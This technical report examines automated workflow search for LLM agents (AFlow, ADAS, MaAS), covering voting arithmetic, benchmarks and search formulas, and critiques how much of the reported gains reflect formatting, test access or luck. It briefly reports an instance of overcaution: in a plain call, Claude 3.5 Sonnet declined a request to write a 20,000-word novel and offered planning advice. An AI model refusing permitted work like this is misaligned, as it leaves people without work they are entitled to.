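# Automated search over LLM agent workflows: where the gains come from when the model does not change

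## What a workflow search changes when the model stays the same

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using weights set during training. People who use a model usually also write instructions for it, decide how many times to call it, connect it to a search engine or a Python interpreter, and add code that combines several outputs into one answer. Since about 2022, researchers have been automating this work with programs that propose a design, score it on questions with known answers, and then propose another, until the budget runs out. Benchmark scores go up, sometimes by ten points or more, even though nobody retrains the model, but it is much less clear what the higher scores imply about the model.

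Madžar and Mekterović classify thirty-three workflow search methods in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2026). Two of the best known are AFlow (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), which uses tree search over workflow code, and MaAS (2025), which assembles a different workflow for each question.

Papers in this field use several names for the same things. In this report, the base model is the language model whose weights stay fixed. The scaffold is everything around it: prompts, code, tools and control logic. A workflow is a scaffold written as a program that makes several model calls in a set order and combines the results. An agent is a system that acts over many turns, for instance by running commands and reading their output. A harness is an agent's scaffold, covering its context, its tools and the loop that keeps it running.

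Workflows often consist of ready-made steps, called operators, such as generate, review, test or vote. A workflow's topology is the choice of steps and of which outputs feed which later steps. It doesn't include the wording of the prompts. A search can use two models. The executor is the base model that answers the questions, and the optimiser, often a stronger model, writes new candidate workflows.

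### One question, four ways to answer it

The simplest approach is a plain call, which sends the question to the model once with no added instructions. Papers label it "IO" (input-output) or "vanilla". *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) shows something close to it, a prompt with one solved example that gives only the final answer. When asked how many apples a cafeteria has left after starting with 23, using 20 for lunch and buying 6 more, the model replied 27 instead of 9.

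In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved example also includes the intermediate steps. With that example, the same model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

Self-consistency, or CoT-SC, samples many step-by-step answers to the same question with some randomness, discards the reasoning and keeps the most common final answer (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*). If five samples for the apple problem end in 9, 27, 9, 3 and 9, the answer is 9.

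A small workflow could instead use one call to draft an answer, say 27, and another to translate the question into a line of Python, 23 − 20 + 6, which an interpreter runs to get 9. Because the two numbers differ, the control code makes a third call, asking the model to revise its answer given the question, the draft and the interpreter's result. The model now answers 9. The workflow used three model calls and an interpreter, which does not make arithmetic mistakes.

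The gains from these steps depend a lot on the model and the task. With PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, Wang and colleagues raised accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 56.5% to 74.4% by voting over 40 samples. When Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini on the same benchmark two years later, the plain call scored 92.7%, chain of thought 92.4% and a vote over five answers 92.7%. But on reading-comprehension questions, chain of thought raised the same model's score from 68.3 to 78.5, and the vote added only 0.3 more. Newer models tend to write out arithmetic steps without a prompt, which probably explains why prompting for them no longer helps on the arithmetic problems.

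### The score belongs to a pair

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, write the score as a function of two things, the model M and the harness H. The same notation works for any scaffold:

J(M, H) = the average of r(τ, x) over tasks x and over runs τ of M inside H

Here r is the grader's score for one run. The average covers runs as well as tasks because the model samples its output, so the same system can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The search problem is to find the H that maximizes J(M, H) while M stays fixed.

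A score J(M, H) measures a model M together with its harness H, even when the harness is only a bare prompt. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) starts from the observation that one model can show substantially different capabilities under different harnesses. The reported gain of a search is J(M, H*) − J(M, H₀), where H₀ is the starting harness and H* is the one the search selected, so a poor H₀ makes the search look better.

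J is an average over all the tasks the system might receive, so nobody can compute it exactly. Researchers instead compare candidates on a validation set, then score the winner on a separate test set. *HarnessFlow* (2026) states the usual rule, which is to make a fixed number of attempts, N, and keep the harness with the highest observed validation score.

The search is a one-time cost, while running the chosen workflow adds a cost for every question. Testing twenty candidates five times each on 100 questions, at five calls a question, takes 50,000 calls. After that, a ten-call workflow costs roughly ten times as much per question as a single call. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the objective as quality minus λ times cost, where λ sets how much quality each unit of spending must add. Seven of the eleven representative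 fixed-workflow methods in the survey include no cost term.

Accuracy on one attempt also does not measure how many tasks are within a system's reach. Kim and colleagues measure this coverage using pass@k at a large k, where pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k complete attempts. Ordinary accuracy is pass@1. If an agent solves a task one time in five, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 64 attempts, so the task is already covered. A harness that lifts the success rate to four in five raises pass@1 a good deal but leaves coverage unchanged. Kim and colleagues call this elicitation. Expansion would mean solving tasks that the original system did not solve in any attempt.

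### Six ways to gain points with the same weights

A search reports one number at the end, and at least six different things can push it up.

1. More samples: the scaffold calls the model several times and keeps the most common answer, or the one that looks best.
2. Better instructions. OPRO, a 2023 program in which a language model rewrites prompts, found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which Madžar and Mekterović report at 80.2% on school arithmetic.
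3. An answer format that the grader accepts. The grading code of Wang and colleagues takes the first number after the words "The answer is", so a correct solution that ends some other way may score zero.
4. Access to tools or documents, such as an interpreter, a test suite or a search index.
5. Splitting the task into parts and giving each part its own call.
6. Lucky selection: the winner happened to do well on the validation questions.

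The later sections test these one by one. Some simple arithmetic already shows what to expect from the last two.

Splitting a task into steps can make the final answer less reliable. Aksu (2026) notes in *Odds Law* that if the answer needs every step to be right and the steps fail independently, their success rates multiply. Three steps at 90% each give 72.9%. A four-step workflow needs about 94.6% on every step to match a single call that is right 80% of the time. So the steps have to be much easier than the whole task, or something has to catch errors between steps.

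A check can make accepted answers more likely to be correct without changing the model. Aksu shows that passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the rate at which the check accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Suppose 60% of drafts are right, or odds of 3 to 2, and the check accepts 90% of right drafts and 30% of wrong ones. The odds triple to 9 to 2, so 82% of accepted answers are right. A check that accepts right and wrong drafts equally often leaves the odds unchanged. The formula assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the drafter's. That is reasonable for a Python interpreter but doubtful when the same model checks its own work, because it may misread the question the same way both times.

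A search can appear to improve accuracy through luck alone. Suppose twenty scaffolds all have a true accuracy of 60%, and each is tested on its own random set of 100 validation questions. Their scores will have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, and the best score will be about 69% on average. On fresh questions, the scaffold with that score would average 60%. Real searches usually test every candidate on the same questions, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

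### Five votes at 60% and at 40%

Voting is the easiest scaffold to build, and it is the natural baseline for any more elaborate workflow that makes the same number of calls. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, and we sample five independent answers. The majority is right if three, four or all five are right, which happens with probability 34.6% + 25.9% + 7.8% = 68.3%. If the model gets the question right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time.

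This is Condorcet's jury theorem, and the effect grows with the number of votes. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculate that 51 voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 92.6% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 7.4% of the time.

The 60% here is the chance of a right answer on a single question. A model that scores 60% on a benchmark may always be right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, in which case voting changes nothing. Most benchmarks contain a mixture of easier and harder questions. Suppose 60% of the questions are easy, with an 80% chance of a right answer, and the others are hard, with a 40% chance. One call scores 64%, five votes score 69.2% and seven score 69.6%. After that, the losses on the hard questions outweigh the remaining gains on the easy ones, and with 101 votes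 the score is below 61%. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, saw this rise and fall with GPT-3.5 on real multiple-choice benchmarks and explained it by the same mixture.

A workflow change can raise average accuracy while making a model less likely to answer many of the questions correctly. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting over 64 samples raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions, respectively.

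Voting works better on questions with free-form answers, such as arithmetic problems, because wrong votes can be split among many answers instead of all going to the same one, as they do on a yes-or-no question. The right answer then needs only more votes than any single wrong answer. List and Goodin extend the Condorcet jury theorem to this case. For example, suppose 51 voters choose among five options, and each picks the right one 35% of the time and no wrong one more than 20% of the time. The most common answer is right 88.3% of the time, even though most individual votes are wrong.

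The gain from voting depends on how often a model's wrong answers to the same question coincide, which *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured. For the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, two wrong answers coincided 38% of the time on open-ended mathematics and 65% of the time on GPQA. With reasoning mode on, in which the model writes a long chain of thought before answering, the figures rose to 51% and 77%. Reasoning mode also made the model wrong less often, so voting had fewer errors to correct. Across the eight models in the study, going from one sample to eight on the mathematics set added 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, in both cases about a quarter of the errors that remained. The gain from voting on a 2022 model is therefore a poor guide to the gain on a strong reasoning model, which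 has much less room to improve.

### The benchmarks that recur

Eight test sets come up again and again in this literature.

- GSM8K contains school arithmetic word problems, each with a single number as its answer.
- MATH contains competition mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty, and workflow papers often keep only the hardest level.
- HumanEval consists of short Python functions to write from a description, and the grader runs unit tests on the result.
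- MBPP is a larger set of basic Python exercises with the same kind of grading.
- HotpotQA poses questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, with a score, F1, for word overlap with the reference answer.
- DROP asks for counting, sorting or arithmetic on the contents of a paragraph and also uses F1.
- GAIA tests general assistants on questions that call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of work.
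- Terminal-Bench gives an agent tasks to complete by typing commands in a computer terminal, and automatic tests inspect what it leaves behind.

The first six benchmarks suit workflows, since each question is complete from the start and the system returns one answer. GAIA and Terminal-Bench need a harness. The older benchmarks also leave little room for improvement. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a plain call to GPT-4o mini scores 92.7% on GSM8K and 87.0% on HumanEval, so even a perfect workflow could add only about 7 points on GSM8K and 13 on HumanEval.

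### Between prompt optimisation and neural architecture search

Workflow search developed from two earlier lines of work, one of which is prompt optimisation. The standard tool for prompt optimisation is DSPy, a programming framework from 2023. A developer writes an application as a chain of modules with declared inputs and outputs, and DSPy writes the prompts. It runs the chain on training questions, keeps the intermediate steps from runs that ended in a right answer, and adds them to the prompts as examples. It does not change the topology the developer wrote.

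Workflow search also draws on neural architecture search, which automates the design of neural networks. Both have a space of possible designs, a strategy for searching it, and a way to estimate how good a design is. A new network usually needs training before it can be evaluated, but a new workflow can run as soon as the optimiser model has written it, so the expense of workflow search comes from model calls.

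Madžar and Mekterović group the methods up to mid-2026 into levels by what they change. The lowest level changes a single prompt, and the next changes the prompts and examples of a fixed program, as DSPy does. AFlow is one level higher and searches topologies. Above it, systems such as MaAS combine parts from a fixed kit. At the top, ADAS and similar systems have a model write whole agents as code. Each level can express more designs than the one below it and is harder to search. *GRAFT* (2026), which breeds new agent programs from old ones, adds that some systems at the top level now modify their own code. Several methods from 2026 try to cut the cost of search by training a model to generate workflows or by reusing a good structure across tasks.

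When a search changes several parts of a workflow, the overall gain does not show which change produced it. Yue and colleagues warn that better prompts can make a poor topology look competitive, so gains from a method that changes both may be credited to the wrong one. Comparing published gains does not resolve this because, as Madžar and Mekterović point out, they rest on different baselines and different sets of benchmarks.

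## AFlow: tree search over workflow code

AFlow's closest predecessor is ADAS, introduced in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024). In ADAS, a language model writes new agents as Python code and keeps an archive of everything it has tried. The model is given a framework of fewer than 100 lines with basic functions, such as one that queries a language model, and has to write only one function, which takes a question and returns an answer. Python can express any computation, so in principle this search space contains every possible workflow.

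*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) summarizes the ADAS loop in four steps: choose which archived agents to show the designing model, have it write a new one, evaluate that agent, and add it to the archive with its score. The archive starts with hand-written designs such as chain of thought, self-consistency and a debate between several copies of a model. In each round, the designing model describes a new idea, writes the code and checks twice that the design is new. If the code fails during evaluation, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it.

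In Hu, Lu and Clune's experiments, GPT-4 designed agents that ran on GPT-3.5. After 30 rounds, the best agent scored 53.4% on multilingual arithmetic, against 39.0% for the best hand-written design, and 79.4 on the reading benchmark DROP, against 65.8. The gains were only 3.7 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 3.0 on GPQA, and each of those scores had a confidence interval of more than three points either way. Hu, Lu and Clune suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge these questions need, which rearranging the model calls cannot supply.

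At least one of the ADAS baselines looks weak. Chain of thought with GPT-3.5 scored 34.9% on GSM8K in the ADAS experiments, while Wang and colleagues had measured 56.5% with PaLM-540B, an older model. The best agent that ADAS found by searching on multilingual arithmetic scored 69.5% on GSM8K, 25.9 points above the best hand-written design, but weak baselines probably account for part of that gap.

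### What AFlow changed

Zhang and colleagues kept the idea of writing workflows as code and changed how the search uses its history. ADAS puts all past designs into the prompt, labelled only with their order and scores, so the prompt fills up with code that has little to do with the next step. AFlow arranges its workflows in a tree. Each node is a complete workflow, and each child is its parent plus one change. When the optimiser model works on a workflow, it reads the changes that earlier rounds tried on it and how each one turned out.

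AFlow also searches a smaller space. In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, a model call has four settings: the model, the prompt, the output format and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. AFlow fixes all of them except the prompt, then searches over prompts and the Python code that connects the calls. This code can include loops, conditions and parallel branches.

The search also gets seven operators to build with:

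- Generate writes an answer or a piece of code.
- Format rewrites a solution in the form that the task requires.
- Review and Revise uses one call to criticise a solution and another to rewrite it.
- Ensemble shows the model several candidate solutions, labelled with letters, and asks it to pick one.
- Test runs code on test cases and, after a failure, gives the model the error message so that it can rewrite the code, up to three times.
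- Programmer has the model write a Python program for the question and runs it, with up to three attempts.
- Custom is a single model call with any prompt that the optimiser writes.

Ensemble has the model read the candidate answers and choose one, whereas self-consistency, which Zhang and colleagues cite as the source of Ensemble, uses code to count identical answers. Ensemble therefore needs another model call and depends on the model's judgement.

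Each benchmark gets only some of these operators. The launch script by didi (2024) makes Programmer available for the two mathematics benchmarks and Test for the two coding benchmarks, and no benchmark has more than four operators. So a person decided before the search began that a Python interpreter helps with mathematics and that running tests helps with code. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *A²Flow*, object that people have to design these operators for each task and that there is no clear evidence the operators are close to optimal. Their system uses a model to extract the operators from solved examples, but keeps AFlow's data split and search loop.

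### One search, step by step

AFlow starts from a blank template, a workflow with one model call and no prompt. It randomly splits the benchmark's questions into 20% for validation and 80% for testing. Then it runs the blank template five times on the validation set and keeps the questions whose scores vary most.

This filter favours questions that the model already solves some of the time. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong has no variance, while one that it gets right in two or three runs out of five has the most. In Kim and colleagues' terms, this steers the search towards elicitation. A workflow that let the model solve questions it had always failed would gain little in validation score, because few of those questions would be left in the validation set.

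It is unclear how much the filter removes in practice. Every score in the MATH log that Zhang and colleagues published is a multiple of 1/595, which fits 119 questions run five times each. A 20% share of their 617 MATH problems would be about 123, so the filter seems to have kept nearly all of them.

The search then runs for up to 20 rounds, and each round has four steps.

**Selection.** AFlow picks an existing workflow to modify. The candidates are the highest-scoring workflows so far (three, by default) and the blank template, which stays in the pool so that the search can start again from nothing. AFlow draws one of the n candidates at random, and candidate i has probability

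P(i) = λ · (1/n) + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

Here sᵢ is the candidate's validation score and s_max is the best score among the candidates. The first term, weighted by λ = 0.2, gives every candidate the same chance. The second term favours high scores, and α = 0.4 controls how strongly.

Suppose three candidates score 50, 53 and 55. The exponentials are e^−2 = 0.135, e^−0.8 = 0.449 and e^0 = 1, which add up to 1.585. Dividing each by that sum gives 8.5%, 28.4% and 63.1%. Multiplying these by 0.8 and adding a third of 20% to each gives chances of about 13.5%, 29.4% and 57.2%.

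This only works if the scores run from 0 to 100. The MATH log records them as fractions between 0 and 1, and Zhang and colleagues do not mention a conversion. With scores of 0.50, 0.53 and 0.55, the formula gives selection chances of 33.0%, 33.4% and 33.6%, so the scores hardly matter. Their appendix also swaps the two constants, setting λ to 0.4 and α to 0.2, which gives 24.2%, 33.1% and 42.8% on the 0 to 100 scale. Someone who rebuilds AFlow from the description could get a noticeably different search, although every version would still extend only the few best workflows and the blank template.

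**Expansion.** The optimiser, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads the selected workflow, the record of earlier changes to it, and logs comparing the workflow's answers with the expected ones. It returns one modification, such as a new operator or a rewritten prompt. Its instructions suggest loops, conditions and techniques such as review, revision and ensembling, and cap the workflow's complexity at 10.

**Evaluation.** AFlow tests each new workflow in five passes over the validation questions and records the mean and standard deviation. A full search on MATH, with 20 rounds and 119 validation questions, therefore takes about 20 × 5 × 119 = 11,900 workflow runs, and each run makes several model calls.

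**Backpropagation.** AFlow records the score, the change, and whether the change improved on the parent. The optimiser receives this record the next time it modifies the same parent. The score also goes into the overall ranking used for selection.

The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the top workflows have not improved for five rounds. It returns the workflow with the best average validation score.

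The names of the four steps come from Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, which judge a position by playing many games from it to the end and passing each result back to all the earlier positions. AFlow has no need for such playouts because every node is already a complete workflow, and it passes each result back only one level. It is closer to repeatedly making small edits to the best workflows so far, with a record of failed edits and an occasional fresh start. Zhang and colleagues argue that AFlow reaches an optimal workflow in finitely many rounds as long as the optimiser always has some chance of finding an improvement, but this guarantees very little about the result after 20 rounds.

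### From a blank template to a winner

On GSM8K, the winning workflow began as a plain model call. Rounds 2 and 3 each added an operator, and rounds 8 and 10 each revised a prompt. Other branches made things worse. In round 5 the optimiser added a review step that changed finished answers without any new reasoning, and accuracy fell. In round 14 it added a step that rephrased the question but overemphasised the word "discount". The winning workflow scored 93.5% on the test questions, 0.8 points more than a plain call.

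In the MATH log, the search had more room to improve, as the blank template scored 48.7% on validation. Adding Programmer and a call that tidies up the answer raised this to 52.4% in round 2. Ensemble raised it to 52.8% in round 3, and a call that writes out a detailed solution raised it to 55.1% in round 5. The workflow that Zhang and colleagues report for MATH has the same structure. It gets one answer through a Python program and three more in prose, then has the model pick among the four. It scored 56.2% on the test questions, so there is no sign that the search overfit the validation set.

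The same log shows roughly how noisy the search is. The optimiser tried three times to add Ensemble to the round 2 workflow and described the change in the same words each time. The three versions scored 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%, a spread of 5.5 points, which is almost as large as the 6.4 points that the search gained overall. How the optimiser happened to write the code and prompts mattered nearly as much as the idea behind them. Three other candidates scored zero, probably because their code crashed. One of those ideas scored 52.1% when the optimiser tried it again four rounds later.

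Some of the gain on MATH may also come from the answer format. In round 2 the optimiser told the model to put its final answer inside a LaTeX box. Zhang and colleagues say the optimiser inferred this from the logs without knowing the grader's rules. Round 8 left the instruction out and scored 43.4%, below the blank template. In one passage they attribute that drop to the missing instruction, and in another to the missing Programmer step. Round 2 introduced both the instruction and the Programmer step, so the log doesn't show how much of the gain came from better calculation and how much from better formatting.

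### The 2024 results

AFlow's main comparison used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to answer the questions for every method. The figures are averages over three runs on the test set.

| Benchmark | Plain call | Self-consistency | ADAS | AFlow | AFlow minus self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68.1 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 73.5 | 4.6 |
| DROP | 68.3 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 | 1.8 |
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 | 3.1 |
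| MBPP | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 | 9.8 |
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 93.5 | 0.8 |
| MATH (hardest level) | 48.6 | 50.4 | 35.4 | 56.2 | 5.8 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 80.3 | 4.3 |

AFlow reports relative gains of 5.7% over hand-written methods and 19.5% over earlier automated search. Its average score of 80.3 is 4.3 points above the 76.0 of self-consistency, the best hand-written method on average, and 13.1 points above the 67.2 of ADAS, the earlier automated search method. Without MBPP, the average gain over self-consistency would be 3.2 points. Later papers report other scores for AFlow, which a later section compares.

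Oddly, ADAS scored below a plain call on five of the six benchmarks, by 18 points on MBPP. Hu, Lu and Clune designed ADAS with an archive that already contains chain of thought and self-consistency, so picking its best entry should do about as well as those two. The 13.1-point gap may therefore come as much from how ADAS was run in this comparison as from tree search being better.

Zhang and colleagues print the workflow that ADAS found for HotpotQA, and it isn't a good one. It makes 14 model calls. Three "experts" answer first. Then, in each of two rounds, one call is supposed to retrieve facts from a knowledge base, another verifies them, and three more refine the answers. A last call writes the final answer. There is no knowledge base, so the retrieval step is just another call to the same model.

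The scores in the self-consistency column may be too low. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same output every time. If they also used that setting for the self-consistency baseline, its five votes were nearly identical.

The cost figures are more favourable to AFlow. Running the HumanEval test set on GPT-4o mini cost $0.022 with plain calls, $0.179 with self-consistency and $0.051 with AFlow's workflow. AFlow's workflow scored 3.1 points higher than self-consistency at less than a third of the cost, excluding the cost of the search.

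Zhang and colleagues also claim that a cheap model with an AFlow workflow can beat GPT-4o at 4.55% of the cost. The figure comes from DeepSeek-V2.5, which used a workflow from the GPT-4o mini search and tied with a plain call to GPT-4o at 93.9 on HumanEval. Most of the saving comes from the price of the model, since plain calls to DeepSeek-V2.5 already cost about a fiftieth as much as plain calls to GPT-4o. The workflow more than doubled DeepSeek's cost and raised its score by 5.3 points. GPT-4o scored 96.2 with the same workflow.

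### What the winning workflows do

The workflow for MBPP, where the gain is largest, appeared in round 14. It generates three candidate functions, has the model pick one and runs it with the Test operator. If the function fails, the model rewrites it using the error message, and if it still fails after three rewrites, the model gets one last call to fix it. An easy problem therefore takes four model calls and a hard one takes eight.

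A large part of the gain probably comes from access to a test. MBPP has no separate set of public tests, so the Test operator uses the first test case of each problem, and Zhang and colleagues do not mention removing that case from the grading. The workflow can therefore check its code against part of the tests used for grading before submitting, while self-consistency and the other baselines have no step that runs code. Using tests is reasonable, since programmers often have them, but the 9.8 points reflect both this extra information and the new arrangement of calls.

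Another workflow from the MBPP search resembles AlphaCodium, a hand-written system for code generation, and asks the model to write three to five extra tests. In the code that Zhang and colleagues print, the Test operator never runs these tests. The workflow only includes them in the prompt for rewriting a failed function. The final winning workflow does not use extra tests.

On HotpotQA, the simple winning workflow generates three answers, picks one, and makes a final call that shortens it to a name or short phrase. The final call helps because extra words lower the F1 score. If the reference answer is "Marie Curie" and the model replies "It was physicist Marie Curie", the reply contains both correct words, but its three extra words reduce the score to 57 out of 100. Removing them raises the score to 100, although the underlying answer is the same. Zhang and colleagues name formatting as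 a factor in these scores.

To measure how much the ready-made operators contribute, AFlow repeated the GSM8K search with only Custom calls. The best workflow scored 93.1%, against 93.5% with operators and 92.8% for the best hand-written method, a debate between several personas. These differences are too small to show much on a benchmark with so little room for improvement. Still, the search built a useful workflow from plain calls. One call solves the problem with algebra, another with a diagram and a third by estimating first, and a fourth compares the three solutions and selects one.

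Zhang and colleagues say that AFlow developed this voting-like structure by itself, but the optimiser's instructions, printed in their appendix, already describe ensembling as generating several answers and then voting. Nothing suggests that they used different instructions for this run. The experiment does show that the optimiser can assemble a voting step without a ready-made one.

AFlow also reports results on tasks with no right answer, which GPT-4o scored. One task was to write a 20,000-word novel. Given the request in a plain call, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined and offered advice on planning a novel. After eight rounds, AFlow had found a workflow that writes an outline, then character profiles, then one chapter at a time, and the same model produced 27,000 words. The average score from three human raters rose from 2 in the first round to 19.3 in the eighth. This is a clear case of a gain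 from splitting a task into parts, because no single call would attempt the whole novel. But the search used the same novel request to choose the workflow and to score it, so it is unknown how the workflow would do on another request.

### Moving a workflow to another model

If a search adapts a workflow to one model's weaknesses, the workflow should help other models less. Zhang and colleagues tested this on HumanEval by running one search with GPT-4o mini as the executor and another with DeepSeek-V2.5, then running the best workflow from each on four models.

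| Model answering the questions | Plain call | Self-consistency | Workflow found with GPT-4o mini | Workflow found with DeepSeek-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.0 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 90.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 93.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.9 | 94.7 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.8 | 93.9 | 95.4 | 94.7 |

Both workflows beat a plain call on all four models, including two that neither search used to answer questions. This suggests that most of what the searches found helps language models in general, at least on short programming problems. Both searches had the Test operator, and running code and repairing it after an error should help almost any model.

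The evidence for matching workflows to models comes from the first row. On GPT-4o mini, the workflow from the DeepSeek search scored 90.8, below self-consistency and 3.9 points below the workflow from GPT-4o mini's own search. Zhang and colleagues conclude that different models need different workflows to do their best.

The evidence for that is weak. The HumanEval test set has 131 problems, so 3.9 points is five problems. On each of the other three models, the two workflows are one problem apart. Even if those five problems were the only ones on which the two workflows differed, chance alone would put all five in favor of the same workflow about one time in sixteen.

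There was also only one search per model. In the MATH log, the same idea can score 47% or 53% depending on how the optimiser writes it, so two searches on GPT-4o mini might well have produced workflows that differ by as much as these two do. DeepSeek-V2.5 also ran at temperature 1, while the other models ran at 0. Comparing several candidates is more useful when they vary, so the DeepSeek workflow could have lost value on GPT-4o mini because of the lower temperature rather than other differences between the models. Several searches per model at one temperature would separate these explanations.

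Hu, Lu and Clune ran a similar test earlier with ADAS on ARC, a set of visual logic puzzles. They took the three best agents from a search with GPT-3.5 and ran them on three stronger models. The agent that ranked third on GPT-3.5, with 12.7%, came first on all three stronger models. On Claude Sonnet it scored 48.3%, compared with 38.7% for the agent that had ranked first. Hu, Lu and Clune suggest that GPT-3.5 is worse at judging its own answers and so needs more elaborate feedback, while stronger models do better with simple feedback and more rounds of refinement. But the three agents' scores on GPT-3.5 were only one point apart, and the test had just 60 puzzles and a margin of error of almost four points. The third agent may have been the best all along, with GPT-3.5 too weak for the difference to appear.

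## MaAS: a different workflow for each question

AFlow produces a single workflow and runs every question in the benchmark through it, easy or hard. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* that this wastes money, because a primary-school sum needs one call while a hard algebra problem may need many. They also think it limits accuracy on benchmarks that mix different kinds of task. GAIA, for example, includes both web searches and file reading, and no single workflow is best for both. Their system, MaAS, learns a probability distribution over many workflows and picks one for each question.

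The idea comes from neural architecture search. Early methods trained and scored candidate networks one at a time. Later ones trained one large network, called a supernet, that contains all the candidates as smaller networks. MaAS builds its supernet out of operators. Training adjusts how likely each operator is to appear in each position, given the question, and also rewrites the operators.

### Four layers and a threshold

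The supernet has four layers, and each layer can use any operator from the same set. Zhang, Niu and colleagues start with eight:

- Chain of thought makes a single call.
- Self-consistency votes over five samples.
- Debate has three copies of the model argue for up to two rounds.
- Self-Refine writes an answer, then criticises and revises it up to five times.
- Ensemble collects answers from three agents and ranks them in pairs.
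- Testing writes test cases for code.
- ReAct alternates reasoning with the use of tools, such as a code interpreter, web search and an external knowledge base.
- Early exit calls no model and ends the workflow.

A small neural network, the controller, chooses the operators for each layer. A lightweight embedding model first turns the question and a written description of each operator into lists of numbers. The controller takes the numbers for the question and for the operators already chosen in earlier layers, and gives every operator a score. MaAS then activates operators, starting with the highest score, until their scores add up to more than 0.3.

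An operator that scores above 0.3 therefore fills a layer alone. If no operator scores above 0.3, two or three run in parallel. Three is the maximum, assuming the scores in a layer add up to 1, because the top three of eight scores then total at least 0.375. With seven working operators, one to three per layer and up to four layers, the supernet contains about 16 million combinations.

Suppose the question is: "A bag holds 4 red and 6 blue balls. If you draw two without putting the first one back, what is the chance that both are red?" The scores below are invented.

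| Operator | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| ReAct | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Self-consistency | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Ensemble | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Self-Refine | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Debate | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Testing | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Early exit | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

In layer 1, chain of thought has the top score, but 0.24 is below the threshold of 0.3. Adding ReAct brings the total to 0.44, so both run. Chain of thought answers 4/10 × 4/10 = 4/25, which is wrong because the first ball stays out of the bag. ReAct runs a line of Python and gets 4/10 × 3/9 = 2/15. In layer 2, Ensemble passes the threshold alone, and its agents compare the answers and settle on 2/15. In layer 3, early exit passes the threshold, so the workflow stops before layer 4. On two easy questions shown by Zhang, Niu and colleagues, early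 exit already had probabilities of 0.37 and 0.47 in layer 2.

The controller's input includes which operators ran but not their answers. In the example, the layer 2 scores would be the same if both operators had answered 2/15. MaAS could therefore choose the whole workflow before making the first call. Early exit depends on how easy a question looks from its wording, and a doubtful answer doesn't extend the workflow.

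Applied literally, the threshold rule always picks the same operators for the same question, but training needs several different workflows per question. Zhang, Niu and colleagues do not say where the randomness comes from. *EvoMAS* (Xu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar controller and draws operators at random, in proportion to their scores, until their total score passes the threshold. MaAS probably does something similar.

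### Two ways to update the supernet

Training maximises the average, over questions q with known answers a and over the workflows G that the controller picks for them, of

U(G; q, a) − λ · C(G; q)

where U measures whether the workflow's answer is right, C is its token cost, and λ is the weight on cost, which Zhang, Niu and colleagues set between 0.001 and 0.01.

The probabilities and the operators need different kinds of update. For the probabilities, MaAS samples four workflows per question, runs them all and gives workflow k the weight

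mₖ = pₖ / Σᵢ pᵢ − λ · cₖ / Σᵢ cᵢ

Here pₖ measures how well workflow k answered, and cₖ is its cost. The update makes workflows with positive weights more likely and the others less likely.

If the four workflows use 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, only the first and third are correct, and λ is 0.01, the weights are 0.499, −0.002, 0.497 and −0.004. The two correct workflows get almost the same boost, although the third used three times as many tokens as the first. Token use can change a weight by at most 0.01, so the preference for workflows that use fewer tokens is slight, but it builds up over many questions.

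Many questions give the controller little information about accuracy. If all four workflows succeed, their weights differ only by cost, and if all four fail, nothing shows which was better. In *Multi-Agent System Search via Active Substructure-aware Policy Optimization*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is by running a system with the same operators as MaAS six times on each of 210 MATH training questions, using GPT-4o mini. The system always solved 43% of the questions, never solved 26%, and had mixed results on the other 31%.

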